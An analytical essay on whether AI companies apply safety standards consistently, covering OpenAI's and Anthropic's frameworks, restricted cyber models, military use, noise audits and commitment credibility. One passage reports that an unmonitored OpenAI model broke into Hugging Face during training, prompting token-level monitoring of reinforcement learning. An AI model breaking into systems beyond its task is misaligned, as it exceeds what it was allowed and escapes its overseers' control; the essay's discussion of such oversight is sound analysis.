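OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, and the April 2025 version dropped it. To be tracked under the new version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible at that scale or cost with 2021 tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed to meet.

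The most likely problem with persuasion is that it's hard to measure, but OpenAI created its Research Categories partly for abilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously, and it didn't put persuasion there either. It also argued that many of the challenges of persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The same is true of pandemics, yet for the most dangerous biological models, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development as well as contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

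Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which defines it to include influence operations and election interference. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so the law explains the change better than any new view of the danger.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating manipulation differently. An influence operation may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts, and the company can recognize them as a campaign only by watching accounts after it releases a model. That justifies more monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the company has no tier for how persuasive a model is.

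OpenAI also handles uncertainty differently for different kinds of risk. It says that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, as it did at first with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. For manipulation, it has set no threshold because of uncertainty. This difference has the weakest explanation of any in the table.

### The price that a decision implies

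Reading the documents shows where a company's rules differ, but not how much the differences matter. For that, an assessor can borrow a method from decision analysis. Whenever a company pays for a safeguard or turns one down, its choice implies a price that it is willing to pay to avert a unit of harm:

> Implied price = cost of the measure ÷ expected harm averted

The expected harm a safeguard averts is the fall in the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a safeguard makes an attack that would kill 100,000 people 0.1 percentage points less likely, it averts 100 expected deaths.

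Suppose a company spends $200 million on that safeguard, or $2 million per expected death averted. It then declines to spend $5 million on improving how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, though this would avert 50 expected deaths at $100,000 each. The first decision implies that the company values averting a death at $2 million or more, and the second implies a value below $100,000, so the two values differ by a factor of at least 20.

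This unevenness leads to avoidable deaths. If the company could move $5 million from the first safeguard to the second measure, with a proportional loss of protection from the first, it would give up 2.5 expected deaths averted and gain 50, a net gain of 47.5 for the same total spending. Even if it couldn't cut the first safeguard, a company that really valued averting a death at $2 million would have bought the second measure as well.

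The company might reply that the assessor has the probabilities wrong. If its safeguard made the attack 2 percentage points less likely, the safeguard would avert 2,000 expected deaths at a cost of $100,000 per death, and most of the apparent inconsistency would disappear. This reply is useful because the assessor can then ask the company why it believes the figure is 2 points and not 0.1. The company might also say that the second measure would cost more than $5 million once it counted the harmless conversations that the chatbot would interrupt. The formula can include such costs, as long as the company counts them for both measures.

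### How uneven prices can get

The best-known evidence on this comes from public health and safety. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent premature death in the United States. They made the estimates comparable where they could, and expressed each as the net cost of saving one year of life.

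| Type of intervention | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All | $42,000 |

Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. At the median cost for each category, $1 million buys about 53 years of life through medical interventions and about four months through toxin control.

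These figures describe possible interventions, not what the country was spending. A follow-up study gathered the annual costs and benefits of 185 of them. NCPA, a think tank, gives the example of controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade. That came to $5.4 million per year of life saved. *Cost effectiveness analysis priorities in health* quotes an estimate that the United States could double the life-years it saves by moving resources to more cost-effective measures.

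A government can't easily make that transfer, since the owner of a phosphorus plant who spends less on filters won't give the savings to a hospital. An AI company has a better chance, because one group of executives controls most of its safety budget. But the comparison itself is harder for AI, because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a probability, whereas Tengs and colleagues could use records of accidents and disease.

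An assessor can still calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the company's spending to make sense, and then ask whether the company believes it is that likely. This doesn't require the assessor to estimate the actual likelihood.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a good candidate for comparison because the company has disclosed its approximate computing overhead. Constantin reports that the monitoring samples every token a model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, which its chief scientist attributed to underestimating what the model could do. After the break-in, OpenAI accepted more overhead because its estimate of the risk rose. A consistent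 company should respond this way, though OpenAI did so later than one would like. To compare this with other kinds of risk, an assessor would ask how much overhead OpenAI accepts for protecting children or detecting manipulation.

### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One vulnerability in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organizations access to the model so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

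Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public indefinitely over one risk is a good test of consistency, because it assessed the same model for other risks at the same time. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though "with substantial uncertainty". For known weapons, it thought its classifiers and other protections kept the risk "very low but not negligible". To guard against the model itself doing damage, Anthropic delayed wide internal use for a 24-hour alignment review.

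Anthropic said it was stricter about cyber risk because it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also had much more direct evidence of cyber risk. The model had found flaws in real software, whereas Anthropic admitted it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed even the lower of its two biological thresholds.

Anthropic's next release fits that explanation, because once the company had cyber safeguards, it treated cybersecurity and biology risks in much the same way. In June it released a new model in two forms, which it describes as configurations of the same system. Claude Fable 5, for the public, blocks high-risk requests in both areas. Claude Mythos 5, which is only for trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 passes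 the blocked requests to an older model, and Anthropic admitted that this would catch some legitimate security work.

The cost is harder to estimate. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also estimated that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, so the program would only need to prevent about one five-thousandth of a year's losses to repay $104 million. But the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and the partners were to start paying once the credits ran out. Anthropic also gave up two months of public sales of its best model, and outsiders don't know how much those sales were worth.

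A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic had removed even its reference to cyber operations two months earlier. Yet Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

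In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, one commenter disputed the view that the policy had failed to control the release. The commenter suggested instead that Mythos Preview posed a specific danger, rather than the more general one of an AI system becoming too powerful. Anthropic could add that its policy is about existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and that an attack can affect 100 million people without coming close to either. Both points explain why the policy didn't apply, but not why a risk serious enough to keep Anthropic's best model off the market has no threshold of its own.

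### OpenAI's version of the same restriction

OpenAI introduced its own restricted cyber model a month after Anthropic, but it restricted something different. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack for a known flaw. Verified defenders get a version that will write one so they can test their own systems. A smaller group, with stricter checks, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also run the attack against a live target.

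OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, which had been on general release for two weeks. So although both companies could call their policy "restricted access", Anthropic had withheld a capable model altogether, while OpenAI had released one and relied on refusals to keep the public from using its dangerous abilities.

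Which approach was right depends on how well the refusals worked and how dangerous each model was without them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both complete substantially longer cyber tasks than its earlier trends predicted. This doesn't show that the two models were equally dangerous, so OpenAI may have been less cautious than Anthropic or may have had a less dangerous model.

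By June the companies had converged, with both restricting similarly capable models to selected users. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI was expanding its partnerships abroad. The remaining difference in who could use the models therefore reflected American trade policy rather than how cautious the companies were.

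### Military work

Companies have changed their positions most openly on military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the ban with a narrower one on developing weapons and harming people. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies later that year. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead AI development in an increasingly competitive world.

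Google's reason is about the benefits of military work, or the disadvantages of leaving it to others. It is not evidence that AI weapons have become less dangerous. In terms of the formula, Google had decided that keeping the pledge had greater disadvantages than before.

Anthropic also sells to the Pentagon, but in February 2026 it refused to drop two restrictions from its terms, which barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and responded by moving to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and said the agreement ruled out similar uses.

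Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. It said that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. An assessor can test that reason by checking whether Anthropic sets a similar standard of reliability for other uses where a mistake could kill, such as running medical equipment or a power grid. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and that objection would still apply if the models never made a mistake.

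The implied price is of little use for judging the surveillance exception, because the harm isn't measured in deaths. It also works badly for weapons, because supporters and critics of military AI disagree about whether refusing the work prevents harm or causes it. Supporters think military AI will save lives by deterring attacks or making strikes more accurate. An assessor can still ask who approved each exception and whether the company would make the same exception for other governments.

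### When unequal treatment is right

A company should sometimes treat two risks differently, and most of the good reasons for doing so affect one side of the formula. One reason is that some harms can't be undone. A company can correct a chatbot's bad advice the same day, but it can't recall stolen model weights or a released virus. Waiting also preserves the option of releasing the model later. So it is reasonable to pay more per expected death to prevent an irreversible harm, but the company should be able to say roughly how much more.

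Poor evidence is a weaker reason because a company that knows little about a risk may be either wasting money on it or badly underprotected. It is fair to spend first on studying the risk and to use a cautious default until the results are in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, while conceding that nobody can yet make safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation. That is a sensible way to handle immature science, and OpenAI could extend a modest version of it to manipulation.

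Legal duties can justify treating two risks differently even when they are equally dangerous. For example, a company has to obey export controls and assess whatever risks the EU lists. The assessor should mark such a row as explained by law and leave it out when judging the company's own priorities.

The last reason is that a rival already offers the capability, so withholding a model prevents less harm for the same sacrifice. Competitor clauses are based on the same reasoning, which has the same limits here.

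### Catastrophes and present harms

Some critics think companies worry about hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of people whom AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had worked together on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models, made this argument in March 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted to focus on the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

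OpenAI's criteria lend the critics some support, because they can exclude a harm based on how it happens, regardless of how many people it kills. Suppose that chatbots contributed to 5,000 suicides over ten years. The harm would be large enough to count as severe, but it would be gradual, and OpenAI could argue that it was neither net new nor irremediable for society as a whole. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people in a day would be much more likely to qualify.

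OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework is only one part of its safety work, and that other parts cover many less severe harms. It set a high bar for the framework so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. That is a fair defense of having a separate document for catastrophes, but it would be more convincing if the company had a comparable document for everyday harms, with thresholds and a named decision-maker.

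Some evidence also contradicts the idea that one concern crowds out the other. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The critics could still be right about company budgets, because engineers and computing power are limited in a way that public concern is not.

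Whether a company should spend more on preventing catastrophes or everyday harms depends on how much harm the next million dollars would avert in each case. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, more than most present harms from chatbots could plausibly cause. But a company can spend a great deal on a catastrophic risk without noticeably reducing it, whereas it can often find out within weeks whether a fix for an everyday harm works. If a company published its safety spending by type of risk, with a rough estimate of what each part achieves, outsiders could check whether it had neglected the cheaper measures.

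## What inconsistency says about how decisions are made

When two of a company's safety decisions are inconsistent, the company may be putting money ahead of safety, as critics often conclude. There are at least four other possible explanations, and an assessor would expect different evidence for each.

In March, a hypothetical company delays a model for three weeks because outside testers got past its biological safeguards in 4% of their attempts. In June, it releases another model on schedule, although the testers succeeded in 6% of theirs.

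| Explanation | What happened in June | What else an assessor would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant difference that outsiders can't see | The June model knew much less biology | A document from before the release that records the difference |
| Learning | Staff had found that most successful attacks produced useless answers | A new written standard, older than the June results, that the company also follows when it is inconvenient |
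| Random variation | Different people made the decision, and they happened to be less strict | Departures in both directions, and different answers when staff judge the same evidence again |
| Separate teams | The June model came from another team with its own limit | Each team consistent with itself, and managers who didn't know that the limits differed |
| Commercial pressure | A rival was about to launch | Looser decisions when more money is at stake, and safety staff who say their managers overruled them |

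A company can easily invent a hidden difference or a lesson after the fact, so any document supporting either explanation needs to date from before the June release. If the company won't share such a document, the assessor can still check whether it is equally relaxed about its other models that know little biology.

The explanations can also combine. Under commercial pressure, staff may settle each close call in favor of release without knowingly breaking a rule, and any single case would look like random variation. Separate teams may explain how a conflict arose, but not why it continued after senior managers heard about it. It is therefore worth telling the company about the conflict and checking a few months later whether it has done anything.

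### How much experts vary by chance

Experts' judgments vary more than most people expect, so random variation may explain some inconsistent decisions even at a company full of them. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to agree, whereas bias is the average error. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of several people estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take. The bias is how much they underestimate the time on average, and the noise is how much their estimates differ.

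An organization can measure its noise with a noise audit, in which many people judge the same case independently. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman calculates the noise between any two people as the difference between their answers divided by the average of the two. If one insurance underwriter sets a premium of $7,250 and another sets $12,750, the difference is $5,500 and the average is $10,000, so the noise is 55%.

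strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes a noise audit at an insurance company, which compared employees' judgments of the same cases. The median difference was about 50% between underwriters and 43% between staff deciding how much to pay on claims. In a survey of 828 senior executives in various industries, the median estimate of how much expert judgments vary was 10%. Criminal judges vary about as much as the underwriters. In a study described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

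These results may not carry over fully to AI companies. Underwriters and judges handle many similar cases separately, while an AI company makes a few large release decisions, often with the same senior people. But one person can also be inconsistent. Kahneman points out that people give different answers to the same problem when they don't recognize that they've seen it before, or when something irrelevant has changed, such as the weather.

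An AI company could audit itself by giving each member of its safety group an old model's test results, with the model's name removed, and asking for the probability that the model crosses a threshold. The members would have to write down their answers before discussing them. Sibony warns that when the boss speaks first, everyone else moves toward the boss's answer, so a unanimous recommendation from a safety group doesn't show that its members agreed independently.

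Outsiders can't run this audit, but they can approximate parts of it. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm and received very different quotes. Similarly, two security researchers with similar credentials could each apply for a company's restricted cyber model and compare the answers. This method works only for routine decisions, and the applicants should be real, because fake applications would waste the company's time and probably break its terms.

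For release decisions, an assessor could give the evidence in one system card to a dozen independent experts and ask each whether the model crosses the threshold. Their answers would show how much the rule leaves to judgment, though they would measure noise among the experts rather than inside the company. If the experts split seven to five, two conflicting decisions by the company are weak evidence of a bad motive. If all twelve agree and the company decided otherwise, it can't easily blame an ambiguous rule, though it may have had evidence that the experts lacked. The embedded assessors now working at OpenAI could run a proper audit if the company let them question the people who make its decisions.

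### When daily work doesn't follow the policy

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for when an organization adopts a policy that its daily work doesn't follow. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations adopt many formal rules because society expects them to, whether or not the rules help with the work. This matters most where results are hard to measure, as in schools. The rules often conflict with efficient work or with each other, and close inspection would expose the conflicts. So organizations leave the work to professionals, keep their goals vague, and make inspection ceremonial. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

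Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". That confidence may even be the best way to get people to work hard. AI safety has the same measurement problem, because it is hard to show how much risk a safeguard removes. An assessor who suspects decoupling could ask staff when a safety review last changed a decision. If nobody can remember a case, the review may be only ceremonial, or the company may have had no dangerous models to stop.

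Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, looked for ways to tell deliberate from accidental decoupling. They studied the social responsibility policies of 17 multinationals, matched by industry and size, using interviews with 169 executives and 190 outsiders such as campaigners and regulators. Some companies carried out their policies and others mostly didn't.

Three of the companies were "faking it". Outsiders couldn't easily see what they did, and their managers thought of social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risks and costs, not as a source of new business. All three put the people responsible for social responsibility in communications or corporate relations.

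Three other companies were "muddling through". Outsiders wanted different things from them, their managers disagreed about the company's responsibilities, and headquarters left much of the work to local units. Crilly and colleagues found little sign that anyone at headquarters meant to deceive. One campaigner who had visited a company's factories in China said even headquarters staff didn't know enough about conditions there.

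Each group had only three companies, so these findings are suggestive at best, and the two patterns don't cover every company that failed to follow its policy. Someone assessing an AI company can still use them to ask whether the safety team reports to the people who build the models or to the people who handle publicity, whether managers in different teams describe the policy the same way, and whether senior managers know when a team isn't following it. The AI industry has the conditions for both patterns, because outsiders see little of what AI companies do, and governments, customers and safety campaigners want different things from these companies.

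A company can also follow its policy without achieving the policy's goal. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls this means-ends decoupling and argues that it has become more common than the gap between policy and practice. An AI company with this problem would do well on compliance but badly on adequacy.

Bromley and Powell expect organizations with this problem to become more complex, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their main goals. So a company that rewrites its safety framework several times a year may be learning, or may have no good way to find out what works.

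Outside scrutiny helps with some of the gaps between what organizations say and what they do. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of nonprofits' management practices with the text of their websites, and found that evaluation kept them from embellishing. But their words and practices still often differed, and ratings led some to play down practices they had.

### How far one conflict should change your mind

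An assessor can rarely rule out every innocent explanation for a conflict between two decisions, but can estimate how much the conflict should count. Suppose a company either has a stable standard and tries to treat like cases alike, or acts on expediency and relaxes its standard whenever keeping it is inconvenient. The assessor compares two similar decisions, asks the company why they differ, and gets no good answer. Suppose the chance of finding such an unexplained conflict is 20% under a stable standard, because of noise and hidden differences between the cases, and 60% under expediency.

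If the assessor began with even odds, the probability of a stable standard is now:

> (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25%

Among 100 companies with stable standards and 100 expedient ones, 20 of the stable companies and 60 of the expedient ones would show a conflict, so only 20 of the 80 companies with conflicts would have stable standards.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. An assessor who began 80% confident in the company would still be 57% confident after the conflict. If a noise audit showed that honest experts often disagree about such cases, the 20% might rise to 40%, and an assessor who began at even odds would end up 40% confident instead of 25%. If the company then produced a convincing document from before the decision, the conflict would be explained and the calculation wouldn't apply.

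An assessor can learn more from the direction of the inconsistencies, because noise should produce strict decisions as well as lenient ones. Suppose five of six departures from a company's usual standard favor release. If each departure was equally likely to go either way, 7 of the 64 possible sequences would have at least five favoring release (six with exactly five and one with all six), so chance alone would produce such a result about 11% of the time.

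The probability that the company is innocent isn't simply 11%, because it also depends on how often commercial pressure would produce the same record. If pressure made each departure favor release 80% of the time, exactly five out of six departures would favor release in 39% of cases, compared with 9% under chance. An assessor who initially considered the two explanations equally likely would then give chance a probability of about 19%. This calculation assumes that the departures are independent. If a single decision to beat a rival led to all five, the assessor has much less evidence than the count suggests.

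### What happens when critics report only lapses

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies and their leaders, listing what they said beside what they did. For example, Anthropic called for governments to create testing and auditing regimes, then lobbied against testing and auditing that California had proposed. ControlAI doesn't count the promises that companies kept, so the list shows that lapses occurred but not how common they are.

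Suppose a critic compares ten pairs of a company's decisions and publishes only the most striking conflict. The critic would find at least one conflict 89% of the time if the company applied a stable standard, and almost always if it decided by expediency. Hearing about one conflict should therefore lower the probability of a stable standard from 50% to only 47%, rather than to the 25% in the first calculation.

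The probability of a stable standard would be over 99% if the critic's full results showed one conflict in ten pairs, but about 2% if they showed six. The number of pairs without a conflict therefore matters much more than how striking the published example is.

Selection also distorts the direction test. Outsiders usually notice when a company releases a model it should have held back, but may never hear that it quietly delayed one. Suppose a company departs from its standard equally often in both directions, and outsiders hear about every lenient departure but only half of the strict ones. Two-thirds of the departures they know about will favor release. If they know about six departures, the chance that at least five favor release is 35%, compared with 11% if they heard about every departure.

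An assessor who reports only broken promises distorts a company's record, and a company that publishes only the promises it kept distorts it in the other direction. An assessor can avoid both distortions by choosing the cases before looking at the results, such as every model a company released in a year, and by also publishing the cases where nothing was wrong.

### Consistency isn't the same as good judgment

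It is tempting to treat the more consistent of two companies as the safer one. Suppose company A always puts the risk from its models 4 percentage points too low, while company B is 2 points too high half the time and 2 points too low the other half. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by squaring them:

> average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose Company A has a bias of 4 and no noise, so its average squared error is 16. Company B has no bias and noise of 2, so its average squared error is 4. Company A has the worse judgment even though it is perfectly consistent. A noise audit measures only whether people agree with each other, so it can be used when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares, such as Company A's bias.

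A company can also become consistent by lowering its stricter standard to match the weaker one. The company in the first example could have avoided the conflict by releasing the March model without a delay. So after finding a conflict, an assessor should consider which decision was right before asking the company to make them match. Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. Sibony says that an algorithm removes noise but may build in a bias. A badly set safety threshold would do the same.

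The opposite mistake is to mark down a company for improving. Suppose a company tolerated attack success rates of 8%, 8%, 7%, 3%, 3% and 2% in six successive releases, and a second company tolerated 8%, 3%, 8%, 2%, 7% and 3%. If an assessor ignores the order, the two companies look equally inconsistent. But the first company seems to have raised its standard after the third release and kept to it, while the second shows no lasting improvement. The assessor should still check that the first company's tests didn't get easier, since that would also lower the rates.

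### Bad faith or changed minds

All of these problems come up in the argument over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and people on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, disagreed about whether the company had acted in bad faith or changed its mind.

The best case that the rewrite reflected changed minds comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led it and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says he always expected the first version of such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, as other big projects of his had. A report he wrote before the change provides some evidence for this. When a commenter quoted a passage that seemed to promise delays whenever safeguards weren't ready, Karnofsky pointed to a later passage in the same report, which said that companies could stop following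 such commitments if a rival who ignored them was close to building more capable models.

The case for bad faith relies on what people at Anthropic other than Karnofsky said. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, had no complaint about Karnofsky's statements. But he had confronted Anthropic employees about what he saw as a broken promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He says they replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. He says they told him they might revise the policy as they learned more, but never told him it depended on what rivals did. If his account is right, Anthropic's staff used the scaling policy to reassure someone who thought the company had broken an earlier promise.

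Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, asked people to change their view of Anthropic and "not always be surprised in the same direction". This is good advice for anyone who keeps expecting more from the company than it delivers, whatever its motives. Repeated disappointments are weaker evidence of bad faith, because one discovery could have led the company to loosen several promises at once. Karnofsky says that political support for slowing AI fell well short of what he had hoped, which would be such a discovery. One commenter replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped create that political climate by dismissing a pause in public.

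Yudkowsky's claim to have been right about the policy all along raised the problem of selecting correct predictions after the fact. A commenter searched for a public prediction that the policy was empty and found none. Another remembered him making such predictions to more than 30 people at a 2024 conference. The first commenter answered that witnesses would remember it differently after two years, and that readers would also need to know what else he had predicted. The same standard should apply to Karnofsky, whose earlier report comes closer to meeting it because anyone can still read it.

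Another commenter complained that few people had mentioned how rich Anthropic's leaders would become when the company went public. That incentive is a reason to start out less confident that Anthropic follows a stable standard, but it can't explain why the policy changed in February, because the leaders had much the same incentive before.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, whatever its motive, broke promises people had relied on and should face consequences even if changing the policy was right. But he credits the company for announcing the change openly, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the policy later. He adds that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to carry out a pause that made no sense just because it had promised to.

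Both sides may be describing Anthropic accurately. Karnofsky could have seen the policy as an early draft while his colleagues sincerely told people that it was binding. That would be closer to muddling through than to faking it, since Crilly and colleagues found that companies muddle through when their managers disagree about what a policy means. Internal messages from 2023 and 2024 could help settle the question. The charge of bad faith would be much stronger if they showed that Anthropic's leaders knew employees were calling the policy binding, didn't believe it was binding, and let the employees continue.

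## What makes a company keep its word

An assessor who can't tell whether a company acted in bad faith can still ask what the company would lose by breaking its next promise. In game theory, a promise is credible when whoever made it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Even a cynical company will keep such a promise. Sincerity isn't enough, because a company may give up a promise it meant if keeping it becomes too burdensome.

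### Promises that stop making sense later

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own choices. In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to free the victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely promises not to, but would have no reason to stay silent once free, so the kidnapper can't rely on the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess a crime to the kidnapper, who could reveal it if the victim talked.

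Schelling also thought that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits. If nobody could sue a company for breaking a contract, nobody would lend it money. The early AI safety commitments had this weakness, since outsiders generally couldn't sue a company just for ignoring its own framework.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People expect this, so they build. The government's plan was the best one when it was announced but stopped being the best once the houses were built, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

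A promise to pause has the same problem. A company gives up little by making one, and it may help the company recruit staff and reassure governments. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be close behind. An assessor can therefore ask whether the company already knew its reason for dropping a promise when it made the promise. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Karnofsky cited weak political support, which was at least partly new information. Competition was not new, because Anthropic already had strong rivals when it wrote the policy in 2023.

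In a 1997 paper on foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of making a threat or promise believable. A government ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it only if it backs down, such as making a public vow that voters would punish it for breaking. It sinks costs when it pays up front, for example by building weapons. An AI company that spends heavily on safeguards has sunk a cost. This may show that it cares about safety, but it doesn't increase what the company would lose by breaking a later promise.

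In Fearon's model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely because neither side can back down. AI companies face a milder version of that risk, since a company that bound itself completely could have to pause even when pausing helped nobody.

### When each company waits for the other

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each choose whether to hold back a risky model or race to release it. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, with company A's value first.

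| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A does better by matching B's choice. Holding back gets A 10 instead of 8 if B holds back, and racing gets A 4 instead of 0 if B races. Both companies would prefer to hold back together, but if each expects the other to race, they will both race and get only 4 each.

A's choice depends on *p*, the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). So holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

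Now suppose the government fines any company that races, which makes racing worth 3 less. A will then hold back if *p* is more than one-sixth. If the fine made racing worth more than 4 less, A would hold back whatever it expected B to do.

A verified agreement can have a similar effect without a fine. Suppose inspectors would notice early if one company started racing, so the other could respond before falling far behind. The company that raced alone would then get 5 instead of 8, and the other would get 3 instead of 0.

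| Arrangement | How likely A must think it is that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | More than 67% |
| Fine of 3 | More than 17% |
| Verified agreement | More than 17% |
| Fine of more than 4 | Any probability |

More rivals make the problem harder. Suppose A has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the arrangement by racing. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is slightly too low for A to hold back without enforcement.

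The problem would also be worse if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8. A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back, so trust would not be enough to stop it. A fine of more than 2 would restore the game in which each company holds back if it is confident enough that the other will.

AI companies usually describe themselves as being in the first game, as Anthropic did when it defended dropping its promise to pause. But a company that intended to race anyway would have good reason to say the same. How a company responds to a specific proposal that would subject it to inspections and fines is better evidence.

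### Who could make an AI company pay

In July 2024, ten months after Anthropic made its promise to pause, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." In Gallagher's summary of their argument, the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to make AI safer has to satisfy these backers to stay at the frontier.

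Anthropic dropped the promise 19 months later, so the prediction was fairly accurate. It's less clear that Anthropic did so "easily", since Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and Anthropic kept some costly protections. Hermle and Leicht also didn't specify when a policy counts as inconvenient, so almost any later weakening would have fit their prediction.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could both weaken and strengthen its promises. Public shareholders may press for faster growth. But American securities law makes a company liable for materially false statements in the documents it files for a share sale, so exaggerating about safety is riskier there than in a blog post.

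Corporate structure gives directors room to act cautiously but rarely forces them to. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This helps directors defend a costly pause. But if they choose not to pause, members of the public can't sue them for getting the balance wrong. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can do that.

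A board may also be unable to use its formal powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive after questioning his candor. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The episode showed that a board can't easily overrule an executive whom staff and investors support, though it didn't test a safety framework.

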